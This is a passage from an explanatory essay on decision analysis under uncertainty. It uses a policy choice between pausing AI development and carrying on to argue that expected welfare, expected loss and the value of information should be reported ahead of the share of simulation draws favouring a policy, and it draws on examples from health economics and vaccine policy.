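A random sample also contains some error from chance, because another 1,000 draws from the same prior would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a share *p* estimated from *n* independent draws, it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For the 43 percent share under the log-uniform prior, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.5 points with 10,000. With 1,000 draws, it cannot exceed 1.6 points under any model, because each draw adds either one or zero to the count.

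With 10 million draws, Jones's 65.1 percent has a standard error of 0.015 points, far smaller than the 44-point gap between the uniform and log-uniform priors in the earlier table. A very large simulation can therefore report a share to several decimal places, but the extra decimals reflect only how well it sampled the chosen prior, and a reasonable change to that prior could move the share by tens of points.

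### Averages that depend on rare draws

The standard error of an average over *n* draws is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation across draws. When the average of D depends on a few extreme draws, *s* is large compared with the average, so the estimate converges slowly as *n* grows.

Suppose a pause costs 0.1 years of consumption and is useless in 999 worlds out of 1,000. In the remaining one, it prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe, a benefit worth 180 years of consumption. The pause's expected net benefit is 180/1,000 − 0.1, or +0.08 years, so the planner should pause.

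A simulation with 1,000 draws can easily miss this. The probability that none of the draws contains the rare world is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. In that case, the average of D is −0.1 and the economist recommends carrying on. There is also a 26 percent probability that the rare world comes up at least twice, which makes the pause look at least three times as valuable as it is. More draws help, but not quickly:

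| Number of draws | Standard error of the share favoring a pause | Standard error of the average of D | Chance that the average has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 points | 0.18 years | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 points | 0.06 years | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 points | 0.02 years | Negligible |

With 1,000 draws, the share is already accurate enough for most purposes. Its true value is 0.1 percent, so a sample that misses the rare world and gives zero is off by only 0.1 percentage points. But the average in the same sample is off by more than twice its true value.

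The economist can't rely on the reported standard error to show that her draws missed the rare world that determines the result. If none of her draws contains that world, D is −0.1 in every draw, so the estimated standard deviation and standard error are both zero.

How serious this is depends on how extreme the outcomes can be. Suppose she wants the standard error of the mean danger to be a tenth of the mean, and the danger is lognormal with a median of 0.5 percent, as in the earlier example. She needs about 170 draws when σ is 1, about 5,400 when σ is 2, and about 810,000 when σ is 3. But if she sets the draws above 1 equal to 1, as before, she needs only about 650 when σ is 3, because no single draw can be enormous. A danger that can't exceed 100 percent is therefore fairly easy to sample if the other quantities have narrow ranges. Sampling is harder in models where the stakes have no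 such limit, such as those that count very large future populations.

### More draws, and better ones

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to run more draws, which takes almost no compute for models as small as the ones here. But the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of draws, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. That may be impractical for a model that takes minutes to run once.

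The economist can get more out of the same number of draws by using the same parameter values for every policy, as in the procedure described at the start, and reporting the standard error of D itself. Consider the log-uniform prior and the pause that costs half a year. With 1,000 draws, the results are as follows:

| | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| W(carry on) | −3.87 | 0.14 |
| W(pause) | −3.60 | 0.11 |
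| D | +0.27 | 0.03 |

The pause's lead of 0.27 is more than nine times its correct standard error of 0.03. The standard error is this small because a sample with too many dangerous worlds makes both policies look worse, so most of the error cancels when she subtracts one from the other within each draw. If she reported only the first two rows, a reader who treated their errors as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.18 for the difference, and the lead would look as though it could easily be due to chance.

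If she had used separate random draws for the two policies, nothing would cancel and 0.18 would be the right figure. She would need 41 times as many draws to bring it down to 0.03.

Neither of these steps is efficient when the important worlds are very rare. It is better to sample those worlds on purpose, so that none of the runs can miss them, and correct for it afterward. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the economist could take 500 draws from the rare world and 500 from the ordinary ones, average D within each group, and weight the two averages by 0.001 and 0.999. Even if the benefit of the pause in the rare world had a standard deviation of 60 years, the standard error of the overall average would be only 0.003 years, against about 0.18 with ordinary sampling.

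Statisticians call this stratified sampling. In a related method, importance sampling, the economist draws from a distribution that favors extreme values and multiplies each result by the ratio of the draw's probability under the prior to its probability under that distribution. With either method, she also has to apply the weights when she calculates the share of draws favoring a pause. Without them, that share would be 50 percent in the sample above, when the true share is 0.1 percent.

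Sampling the tail removes chance error from the estimate, but the rare world's weight of 0.001 still comes from the prior. If its probability is 1 in 2,000 instead, the expected net benefit of the pause is −0.01 years and the planner should not pause. No number of draws can show whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 is correct, because the simulation uses whichever probability the economist chose.

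## Arguments for counting draws, and the replies

The 1-in-1,000 example shows why some people distrust expected welfare. Halving the probability of one rare world reverses the choice of a planner who maximizes expected welfare, but it only lowers the share of draws favoring the pause from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. A planner who follows the majority of draws would not pause in either case.

### When a few draws decide

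Philosophers call a way of choosing "fanatical" if a large enough prize always beats a certain good outcome, however small the chance of winning the prize. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who promises his victim an immense reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think the victim should keep his wallet. Someone who opposes a pause could say that the planner in the 1-in-1,000 example makes the same mistake as a victim who hands it over.

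It is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) with a chain of trades. A person starts with a guaranteed prize. In each trade, she accepts a 1 percent cut in her probability of winning in return for a prize many times larger. Every trade looks sensible, but after 1,000 of them she has given up the guaranteed prize for a 1-in-23,000 chance of an enormous one.

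She can accept this result, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. She can refuse one of the trades, which they call timid because it means turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a minute extra risk. Or she can deny that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. A planner who compares policies in pairs and follows the majority of draws has in effect taken this third option, since her preferences can form a cycle.

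The objection has little force against the pauses considered so far. The pause in Example A is worthwhile only when the danger is above 1.4 percent, which is not a tiny probability. The objection has more force when W includes future generations. If they make *V* a million times larger, the pause is worthwhile whenever the danger is above about 1 in 70 million.

Counting draws doesn't help in that case, because each draw's W is already an expected value over catastrophe and survival and so includes the enormous *V*. All three danger levels in Example A are far above 1 in 70 million, so 100 percent of draws now favor the pause. Counting ignores stakes when it compares one draw with another, but the stakes still affect which policy each draw favors, and the mugger's argument relies on that effect.

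Between draws, counting goes much further than the objection requires, because a planner who follows the majority can disregard the stakes in up to half of her draws. Some philosophers think people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and the 18th-century naturalist Buffon put the limit at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But the dangerous draws in Example A have a probability of 20 percent, and even the 1-in-1,000 world has a probability ten times Buffon's limit.

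A planner who wants to ignore outcomes below some probability threshold also has to decide what counts as one outcome. In a simulation with 10 million draws, each draw has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so any threshold above that would exclude every draw if she applied it to them individually. She has to group the draws first, and the policy she ends up favoring can depend on how finely she groups them.

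A separate and more serious worry is that the most extreme draws are poorly known, because they come from the tails of the prior, where the economist has the least evidence. One response is to discard some draws at each end of the range and average the rest. The table shows the result for a lognormal danger with a median of 0.5 percent and σ of 2, where the pause costs half a year and 30 percent of draws favor it.

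| Draws discarded at each end | Average D of the remaining draws |
|---|---|
| None | +0.63 |
| 1% | +0.35 |
| 5% | +0.03 |
| 10% | −0.11 |
| 25% | −0.26 |
| All but the middle draw | −0.32 |

The last row is the median, which has the same sign as most of the draws. A planner who counts draws therefore decides as if she trusted only the middle of her prior. The case for this pause does depend on the tail, since it disappears if she discards about 6 percent of the draws at each end. But the draws discarded at the top are those with a danger above roughly 11 percent, and some forecasters' best estimates are that high.

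Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a better remedy in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He argued that a person should adjust a rough estimate toward what she would have believed without it, and adjust it further the weaker the evidence behind it. In the pause model, this means changing the prior. If the planner concludes that σ should be 1 rather than 2, the average net benefit of a pause falls from +0.63 to −0.20, and she decides against it. Her distrust of extreme draws has then reversed her decision through an assumption she can identify.

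### Policies that do acceptably in many scenarios

Some analysts think that no prior for the danger from AI is trustworthy enough for this kind of calculation. They call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for such cases and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners have since used the method for water supply on the Colorado River and flood protection in Louisiana.

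The analysts and decision makers first agree on the possible policies, the uncertain inputs and the measures of success. The analysts then run every policy through hundreds or thousands of scenarios that span the plausible range of the inputs, and search the results for the conditions under which a promising policy fails. If a pause does badly mainly when the danger is low and AI would cure many diseases, they might redesign it, for example by exempting medical research, and run the scenarios again.

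This method also produces percentages, but they differ from the share of draws favoring a pause in two ways. The scenarios are usually not sampled from anyone's prior, so a percentage of them is not a probability, just as a count of the cells in Bostrom's table is not. Analysts also typically count the scenarios in which a policy does acceptably, rather than those in which it is best.

Suppose that in Example A a policy is acceptable when its total loss, from the risk of catastrophe and from forgone growth, stays below some limit. For dangers of 0.2, 1 and 10 percent, carrying on loses 0.36, 1.80 and 18.0 years of consumption respectively, and the pause loses 0.79, 1.94 and 14.9.

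| Largest acceptable loss (years of consumption) | Draws in which carrying on is acceptable | Draws in which the pause is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.9 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 15 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The pause is best in only 20 percent of draws, whatever the limit, but with a limit of 15 it is acceptable in all of them. With a limit of 1.9, carrying on is acceptable in more draws than the pause, and with most limits the two tie. The share of draws in which a policy is acceptable is therefore useful only if the limit is independently justified. A legal ceiling on risk, like the ones Gan studies, could justify it. If the law allowed a probability of catastrophe of up to 9 percent, the pause would comply in every draw, because it reduces the highest probability from 10 to 8 percent.

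Analysts can instead measure regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy in the same scenario. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a person without probabilities should look up each policy's largest regret and choose the policy for which it is smallest. This rule, minimax regret, gives the following results:

| | Largest regret of pausing | Largest regret of carrying on | Minimax regret | Expected welfare | Majority of draws |
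|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.43 | 3.10 | Pause | Pause | Carry on |
| Example B | 4.64 | 0.26 | Carry on | Carry on | Pause |

In both examples, a planner who uses minimax regret, which requires no probabilities, therefore makes the same choice as one who maximizes expected welfare and the opposite choice from one who counts draws. Deep uncertainty is a reason to doubt the probabilities, and the share of draws depends only on them. Minimax regret uses only the sizes of the gains and losses, which counting leaves out.

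It also leads to a good choice when the long pause from the acceptability-frontier example is an option. The largest regret is then 3.9 for carrying on, 1.39 for the long pause and 0.8 for the short one, so the planner chooses the short pause, as she would if she maximized expected welfare.

Minimax regret has its own defects. One is that it ignores probabilities, whereas counting draws ignores the size of the gains and losses. If the dangerous draws in Example A made up 1 percent of the total instead of 20, the largest regrets would be the same and a planner using minimax regret would still pause, at an average loss of 0.32 years. She is also more vulnerable to the mugger than someone who maximizes expected welfare, because she would not consider how likely he is to be lying.

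Her choice can also depend on policies that she rejects. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 in one scenario and 0 in another, and a short pause is worth 6 and 3. The largest regret is 3 for carrying on and 4 for the short pause, so she carries on. If a long pause worth 0 and 8 is also available, the largest regret is 8 for carrying on, 5 for the short pause and 10 for the long pause, so she switches to the short pause.

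Robust decision making doesn't commit anyone to this rule. Lempert and his colleagues also recommend working out how likely the unfavorable scenarios would have to be for a different policy to be better. In Example A, this cutoff is L/(L + G), or about 10 percent. People who could never agree on a complete prior may still agree on whether the probability is above or below 10 percent.

### What a cautious planner would count

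A policy that is best in 80 percent of draws may feel safer than one that is best in 20 percent. But a planner who is risk-averse in the economic sense cares more about a loss when she is already badly off, so she gives extra weight to the draws with the worst outcomes instead of counting every draw equally.

In Example A, the worst draws under either policy are the 20 percent with a danger of 10 percent. If the planner gives them double weight, they make up a third of the total weight, and the average benefit of the pause rises from 0.335 to 0.80 years. Caution therefore strengthens the case for the pause, even though the pause is worse in most draws.

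The direction of the effect is harder to predict in Example B. If the planner gives double weight to the draws in which the pause costs five years of consumption, the pause's average loss grows from 0.72 to 1.37 years. But a pause costs that much only where AI would make people much richer or healthier, and these may be the most fortunate worlds under either policy. A risk-averse planner would then give them less weight. Their weight would have to fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent before she preferred the pause, so only a very cautious planner would choose the policy that most draws favor.

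Medical statisticians have developed a rule for cautious decision makers that also uses the sizes of losses. Ades, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment recommendations based on Network Meta-Analysis*, call it loss-adjusted expected value. They start from a new treatment's average advantage over a standard one. They then subtract the expected loss from choosing it, which is the average, over all draws, of how much worse it is than the standard treatment, counting zero where it is better. In the earlier notation, with the new option in place of the pause, the result is

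pG − 2(1 − p)L

The rule therefore counts each loss from the new option twice. If carrying on is the standard policy, the pause in Example A scores 0.62 − 2 × 0.285 = +0.05, so it passes narrowly. In Example B, the pause scores −1.65.

This caution differs from risk aversion about outcomes, and in Example A the two have opposite effects. Risk aversion that doubles the weight on the most dangerous worlds makes the pause look better, but doubling the weight on losses from pausing makes it look worse. Ades and colleagues penalize uncertainty about whether the new treatment is an improvement, whatever its source. They warn that the rule may not suit life-threatening conditions, because people in poor health are often willing to take risks. A planner facing a threat to everyone's life has reason to heed that warning.

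The rule also favors whichever policy is already in place. Suppose the proportion of dangerous draws in Example A varies. Under the rule, if carrying on is the current policy, the planner should start a pause only if the proportion is above 19 percent. If a pause is already in force, she should end it only if the proportion is below 5 percent. Under expected welfare, the threshold is 10 percent in both cases.

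Ades and colleagues use an artificial example to show how much their rule differs from counting draws. Three treatments improve on the standard one by averages of 1, 2 and 3 units. The first is almost certain to be better, and the other two each have a 97.7 percent probability of being better. Ranking by probability puts the treatment with the smallest average improvement first. Their rule, loss-adjusted expected value, gives scores of 1.0, 1.99 and 2.99, which is the same order as the averages.

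Ades and colleagues then applied several rules to ten network meta-analyses behind NICE guidelines, each covering between 4 and 40 treatments. A network meta-analysis combines trials of many treatments, including treatments that no trial has compared directly with each other. To allow for more than one recommendation, they first selected the treatments that beat the standard one, then kept those that were not worse than the best by more than a clinically important amount.

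Choosing by expected value produced a median of five recommendations. The loss adjustment removed between zero and three of them, with a median of two, and never changed which treatment ranked first. In the smoking-cessation analysis, for example, the expected-value rule selected six of 13 treatment classes and the adjusted rule selected five.

Rules based on probabilities did less well. Ades and colleagues ranked treatments by the probability of being best and took as many as the expected value rule selected. This gave the same set in seven of the ten analyses. Using the probability of beating the standard treatment by a set margin gave the same set in only five. A rule from GRADE, a widely used system for assessing medical evidence, requires 97.5 percent confidence at each step. In three analyses, it left out the treatment with the highest expected value.

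These comparisons measure agreement with expected value, not patients' health, so they can't show that the probability rules did harm. Ades and colleagues also judge rankings by their own standard, which requires a valid ranking to reward a higher average and penalize uncertainty. A rule designed to do both has an obvious advantage. Their main finding is still informative, because it shows that planners in ten real decisions could be cautious without departing far from the averages.

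A national agency that makes many decisions has little reason to be risk-averse, because it can expect its errors to average out. A patient who chooses only once does have reason to be cautious. A decision about an AI pause is like the patient's because there are few chances to repeat it and the worst outcome is permanent.

### Who has to prove what

A government may want strong evidence before it interrupts an industry, just as a court requires strong evidence to convict. The share of draws favoring a pause seems to measure that evidence. On this view, the evidence is too weak if a pause is best in 20 percent of draws, and perhaps even if it is best in 80 percent.

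The health economist Karl Claxton criticized this way of thinking in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999). Researchers had been testing whether a new treatment's net benefit was significantly different from zero, and recommending the existing treatment if it wasn't. Claxton argued that the conventions behind these tests are arbitrary and irrelevant to which treatment to choose. Patients will get some treatment either way, so the agency should choose the one with the highest average net benefit. If it rejects that treatment because the result isn't significant, patients lose the difference. In his account, the spread of net benefit matters only for the separate decision of whether to gather more evidence.

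In Example A, neither policy reaches the 95 percent confidence that researchers conventionally require. A government that required that much confidence before changing policy would let laboratories continue if they were already at work and would keep a pause if one were in force, so the same evidence would lead to opposite policies.

Claxton's critics can reply that changing a policy has costs, especially if the change is hard to undo. This is a good reason to be slow to change, but the costs belong in W. Suppose officials are reluctant to lift a mistaken pause, and the delay reduces consumption by an extra *c* years' worth in the 80 percent of draws where the pause is worse. The average net benefit is then 0.335 − 0.8*c*, so the pause is still better unless *c* is above 0.42 years, or about five months.

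Irreversible choices need one more correction. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a planner who expects better information should put a lower value on a choice she can't undo, even if she is not risk-averse, because that choice would prevent her from using the information. Claxton later accepted a version of this point in a paper with Susan Griffin and others. *Dangerous Omissions* (2011) argues that approving a treatment can make it harder to run the trials that would show whether it works.

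For AI, the correction could favor either policy. Nobody can reverse a catastrophe or easily recall a dangerous technology that has spread, which counts against carrying on. But if people die during a pause from diseases that AI would have cured, that loss is also permanent, which counts against pausing. A planner can account for both kinds of loss by including them in W, but not by requiring a particular share of draws to favor a policy.

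Britain's vaccine committee, the JCVI, has a formal rule about probabilities, and the reasons for it are a good test of the argument. JCVI's *Code of Practice* (2013) includes a 2012 report by a working group on uncertainty, which recommends two conditions for a vaccination program. The committee's most plausible estimate of the program's cost must be no more than £20,000 per QALY (a year of life in full health), and the probability that the true cost is above £30,000 per QALY must be no more than 10 percent.

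Neither test uses the rule that Bilcke and Beutels criticize, which is to pick the option most likely to be cost-effective. Under the code, when several vaccines compete, the health department scores the bids in a way that aims to maximize expected net health benefit.

The second test also partly reflects how bad an error would be. The committee estimates that producing a QALY elsewhere in the health service costs £20,000, so a program that costs £30,000 per QALY produces only two-thirds of the health it displaces. The committee therefore tolerates small losses but limits the probability of large ones.

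The working group gave reasons for this limit. A vaccination program is difficult to stop, and stopping it can do damage, so a mistake could last a long time. The program could also use up capacity that a better vaccine would need later. The group presented the 10 percent figure as a reasonable compromise between its members' values rather than as technical advice, and wanted the committee to apply it to every vaccine. Officials had previously worked to a standard in which about 95 percent of simulated scenarios fell below £30,000.

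The group also expected the rule to give manufacturers an incentive to collect and publish evidence. This may be the best argument for a burden of proof, and it doesn't depend on the burden falling on those who want change. A laboratory that opposed a pause in AI development would benefit from leaving the danger unmeasured if the government needed high confidence to impose one, but it would benefit from measuring the danger if it had to show that continuing was safe.

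CEMIPP (2016), a group that reviewed the committee's methods for the Department of Health, faced this problem when it considered whether to withdraw existing vaccines. It called the 10 percent rule the "harm to the NHS" test and kept it for new programs, with lower price limits. Applying the test to existing programs would put too much weight on uncertainty, and requiring the same confidence before withdrawing one would protect poorly studied programs. CEMIPP recommended deciding withdrawals by the central estimate and considering the risk of harm informally.

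The UK government's *Cost-effectiveness methodology for Immunisation Programmes and Procurements (CEMIPP)* (2019) rejected the lower £15,000 threshold for the central estimate, but listed the advice on withdrawals among the recommendations that reflected good practice.

It is unclear whether the 10 percent test still applies. The committee's current web page, JCVI's *Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation*, doesn't mention it. The committee reports there that the code is under revision. Until the revision is complete, it will treat a program as cost-effective if the health benefits exceed the costs with each QALY valued at £20,000. The health minister Sharon Hodgson used nearly the same words in an April answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Meningitis* (2026). She had been asked whether the committee would follow NICE, which was raising its own range from £20,000–£30,000 to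 £25,000–£35,000.

The test may seldom have changed a decision anyway. In *Cost-effectiveness of routine COVID-19 adult vaccination programmes in England*, Keeling, Hill and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest price per dose that would pass each test and used the lower one. For the groups they studied, this was generally the price from the central estimate.

The first test has a more serious weakness. The working group recommended basing the most plausible estimate on the most likely parameter values or, in particular cases, on the median of a simulation. Either estimate can differ greatly from the mean when the results are skewed, so using it in place of the mean repeats the error of counting draws.

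Suppose a government adapts the two tests to a pause, requiring that it look worthwhile on a central estimate and have no more than a 10 percent chance of losing more than half a year of consumption. In Example A, the pause never loses more than 0.43 years, so it passes the second test. It passes the first if the government uses the mean, +0.335, but fails if it uses the median, −0.428. In Example B, the pause has a 20 percent chance of losing 4.64 years, so it fails the second test. If the government uses the mean in the first test, it makes the right choice in both examples.

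The harm test's 10 percent allowance would be far too generous for a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 9 percent probability that full-speed AI development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's scenario, and no danger otherwise. Continuing at full speed then passes the test, because it has only a 9 percent chance of losing 26.5 years of consumption compared with the pause. But the pause is better by 1.93 years on average.

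## How to report the result and its uncertainty

Officials who hear only that continuing at full speed has a 9 percent chance of being the worse policy may think it is fairly safe. The economist's simulation has already calculated how large the loss is in that 9 percent of draws, and she should report that too.

### A procedure

She can report the results of any such model in six steps, in this order:

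1. List the policies she compared, including the length of each pause.
2. Give each policy's expected welfare, with the standard error of the differences between policies.
3. Name the expected-value-optimal policy.
4. Give each policy's expected loss, its average shortfall from the best policy in each draw.
5. Give the share of draws in which each policy is best, as a measure of how uncertain the choice is.
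6. State which changes to the prior would reverse the choice.

The shares of draws favoring each policy come after the optimal policy, because a reader who sees the shares first may mistake them for a ranking of the policies. A reader who stops at the optimal policy can still choose correctly under the model.

### Expected loss and the value of perfect information

Suppose a planner chooses policy *a* and the true parameters turn out to be *t*. Her loss is the welfare of the best policy for those parameters minus the welfare of the policy she chose:

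loss(a, t) = max over b of W(b, t) − W(a, t)

The loss is zero in draws where she chose the best policy, and it is never negative. In the earlier example with a compromise policy, the losses are as follows:

| Proportion of draws | Carry on | Short pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 45% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected loss | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The short pause has the lowest expected loss, and it also has the highest expected welfare, at 8.1. The two always go together. To see why, average both sides of the definition over the draws:

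expected loss of a = E[max over b of W(b, t)] − E[W(a, t)]

The average of the maximum doesn't depend on *a*, so it is the same for every policy (9.9 in this example). Each extra unit of expected welfare therefore lowers a policy's expected loss by one unit, so the policy with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected welfare.

The 9.9 is also the average welfare of a planner who learns the true parameters before she chooses. Without that knowledge, the best she can do is 8.1. The difference of 1.8 is the expected value of perfect information. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

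E[max over a of W(a, t)] − max over a of E[W(a, t)]

The expected value of perfect information equals the expected loss of the policy with the highest expected welfare, which is always the lowest expected loss of any policy. An economist who reports every policy's expected loss has therefore already reported the value of perfect information.

In Example A, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3.1 = 0.62 years of consumption, and pausing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.356 = 0.285 years. The pause's expected gain is therefore 0.335 years. Learning the true danger before choosing would be worth 0.285 years, or about three and a half months of consumption per person.

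In the euro example from Bilcke and Beutels, treatment A is best in half of the draws but falls short by an average of €36,150 in the others, so its expected loss is €18,075. Treatment B is best in only a quarter of the draws but falls short by an average of €21,683 in the others, so its expected loss is €16,263. B is therefore the better choice, even though A is best in more draws.

Expected losses depend on which policies are compared. If the planner in Example A can also choose the long pause from the acceptability-frontier example, the expected loss is 0.78 years for carrying on, 0.445 for the short pause and 1.03 for the long one. The short pause is still better than carrying on by 0.335 years, but perfect information is now worth 0.445 years instead of 0.285, because a planner who knew the danger was high would choose the long pause. Readers therefore need the list of policies to interpret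 the expected losses and the value of perfect information.

### Why the share doesn't measure the stakes

Suppose a pause is better than carrying on by 0.01 years of consumption in half of the draws and worse by the same amount in the other half. The share of draws favoring a pause is 50 percent, and perfect information is worth 0.005 years, or less than two days. If the gains and losses are 10 years instead, the share is still 50 percent, but perfect information is worth five years.

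*Better Informing Decision Making with Multiple Outcomes Cost-Effectiveness Analysis under Uncertainty* compares usual care with a health service called PEACH in 10,000 simulated replicates. At one pair of prices for the health outcomes, usual care has the lower expected loss, although PEACH is better in 4,905 of the replicates. The split is nearly even, but the stakes are high, since perfect information would save $3,172 per participant.

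The value of information can also be large when nearly all draws favor the same policy. If the earlier planner, who thinks AI is dangerous only in Gan's scenario, gives that scenario a probability of 1 percent instead of 2 percent, carrying on is better in 99 percent of draws and by 0.23 years on average. Perfect information is still worth 0.265 years, almost as much as in Example A, where the draws split 80 to 20.

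The share can even stay fixed while the value of information changes a great deal. The following table varies the value of a life in Example A:

| Value of a life (years of consumption) | Share favoring a pause | Expected loss of carrying on | Expected loss of pausing | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 108 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 180 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
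| 240 | 20% | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Perfect information is worth the most when the value of a life is 108 years, because the two policies have equal expected welfare there. Away from that value, one policy has higher expected welfare, so new information is less likely to improve the choice by much.

Bilcke and Beutels found this pattern in a model of typhoid vaccination in Nepal. They compared four options over 2,000 draws. These are the results if the government will pay $250 to prevent the loss of one year of healthy life:

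| Option | Share of draws | Average loss when not the best | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 70.6% | $58.2 million | $17.1 million |
| Routine vaccination | 0.2% | $18.5 million | $18.5 million |
| Routine, plus a one-time campaign up to age 5 | 7.25% | $15.8 million | $14.6 million |
| Routine, plus a one-time campaign up to age 15 | 21.95% | $19.9 million | $15.5 million |

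The campaign up to age 5 is the best choice, although it ranks first in only 7.25 percent of draws. No vaccination ranks first in 70.6 percent of draws, but a government that chose it for that reason would lose $2.5 million more on average.

The shares are also misleading about when the government should worry most. Perfect information is worth $14.6 million at a price of $250 and less than $10 million at $750. Yet the choice looks more uncertain at about $700 than at $250, because at about $700 no option is best in more than half of the draws.

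### Waiting to learn

A share near 50 percent is not enough reason for a government to postpone its decision until it knows more. If perfect information is worth two days of consumption, the government might as well choose either policy now. If it is worth five years, a delay could be worthwhile, provided that research can find the answer in time.

The value of perfect information is the most that any research could be worth. In Example A it is 0.285 years of consumption, which at Jones's values is about $15,800 per American, or $5.4 trillion for the U.S. population. These figures come from an invented prior, but they illustrate how a small gain per person can justify a lot of research when a decision affects everybody.

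Real studies are worth less than perfect information because their results can be wrong. Suppose a safety test indicates whether the danger in Example A is 10 percent or one of the two lower levels. If the test is right 90 percent of the time at every danger level, the planner should pause when it gives an alarm and carry on when it doesn't, and the test is worth 0.19 years. If it is right 70 percent of the time, it is worth only 0.01 years. At 60 percent, it is worth nothing, because she should pause whatever the result. Health economists call the value of an imperfect study the expected value of sample information.

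The government also has to choose a policy for the period of the study. Vervaart describes a health agency's two options for a new drug. It can approve the drug while researchers collect more data, or wait to decide until they have finished. Waiting avoids a mistake that would be hard to reverse, but patients may lose health benefits in the meantime. The agency subtracts those losses and the cost of the study from the value of the new data.

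Suppose a government has to set policy for the next 12 months, and a study will reveal the true danger after three of them. If the gains and losses in Example A build up evenly over the year, the options compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected gain over carrying on all year |
|---|---|
| Pause all year, without using the study | 0.335 years |
| Carry on for three months, then choose | 0.465 years |
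| Pause for three months, then choose | 0.549 years |

The best plan is to pause during the study and then decide whether to continue the pause. Continuing AI development during the study is better than committing to a full year's pause only if the study takes less than about five and a half months.

The benefits of a pause may not build up evenly, and the option to pause may lose its value. Gan examines a 12-month pause in which researchers learn nothing but the laboratory's computing power keeps growing, so the laboratory passes through the later stages of development faster afterward. If the pause starts at once, it adds 0.028 to cumulative risk while it lasts and removes 0.201 afterward. The risk added during the pause grows as the paused model becomes more dangerous, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises cumulative risk overall.

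In that scenario, a government that studied the question for more than a year would have lost the chance to benefit from this kind of pause. The result depends on an assumption about speed. Gan notes that the faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of development.

An economist can also calculate which input is most worth studying. Of the 24 uncertain inputs in the Nepal model, it is the probability that a typhoid patient goes to the hospital. Learning it exactly would be worth up to about $10 million at a price of $250, but only $14,815 at a price of $50. At $50, learning any other single input would be worth nothing, because the government would choose no vaccination whatever it learned.

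### Wording the result

Here is a poor way to report Example A:

> Pausing AI development is optimal in only 20 percent of simulations, so the model favors carrying on.

The sentence leaves out the gains and losses, so the reader has no way to check the conclusion. A better report would be:

> We compared no pause with a pause that removes a fifth of the danger and costs half a year of consumption. The pause raises expected welfare by 0.34 years of consumption per person (standard error 0.01, from 10,000 draws). It is better in 20 percent of draws, by an average of 3.1 years, and worse in the other 80 percent, by an average of 0.36 years. Learning the true danger before choosing would be worth 0.285 years. Not pausing would have the higher expected welfare if the probability of the most dangerous case were below 10 percent, instead of the 20 percent we assumed.

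If there is room for only one sentence, the economist can write that a pause has higher expected welfare, by 0.34 years of consumption per person, but is the better policy in only 20 percent of draws.

The last sentence of the longer version covers a single assumption. A full report would include a table like this one, which changes one input at a time:

| Input | Value in Example A | Carrying on is better if the value is |
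|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most dangerous case | 20% | below 10% |
| Danger in that case | 10% | below 5.3% |
| Fraction of the danger that a pause removes | 20% | below 12% |
| Cost of the pause | 0.5 years | above 0.84 years |
| Value of a life | 180 years | below 108 years |

The economist should also test combinations of changes, because several modest changes together can reverse the choice. If the fraction removed, the cost and the value of a life each move halfway to their limits in the table, the pause becomes worse by an average of 0.13 years.

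Authors also need to explain what the share is a percentage of. In *Cost-effectiveness of Transforaminal epidural steroid injections for patients with ACUTE sciatica*, ter Meulen, Maas and colleagues (2024) report a Dutch trial of steroid injections for sciatica, a type of nerve pain in the leg. They write that a probability of 0.7 means the treatment will be cost-effective "in 70% of cases". A reader could take this to mean 70 percent of patients. But cost-effectiveness depends on average costs and benefits across all patients, so at a given price the treatment either is or isn't cost-effective. The 0.7 measures how confident the researchers can be that it is.

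ter Meulen and colleagues also argue that the injections are not cost-effective because the probability never reached 0.7. Their averages support the conclusion more directly. The injections cost society an extra €1,839 per patient and added 0.008 years of full health, which comes to about €234,000 per year.

*Cost-effectiveness of an integrated lifestyle intervention for obesity in southern Italy* has clearer wording. It reports that the program was not cost-effective "in 32.3% of draws" when a year of healthy life is worth €30,000. It also gives the average cost, €29.69 million, and the average gain, 1,391 years of healthy life, which imply an average net benefit of about €12 million at that value.

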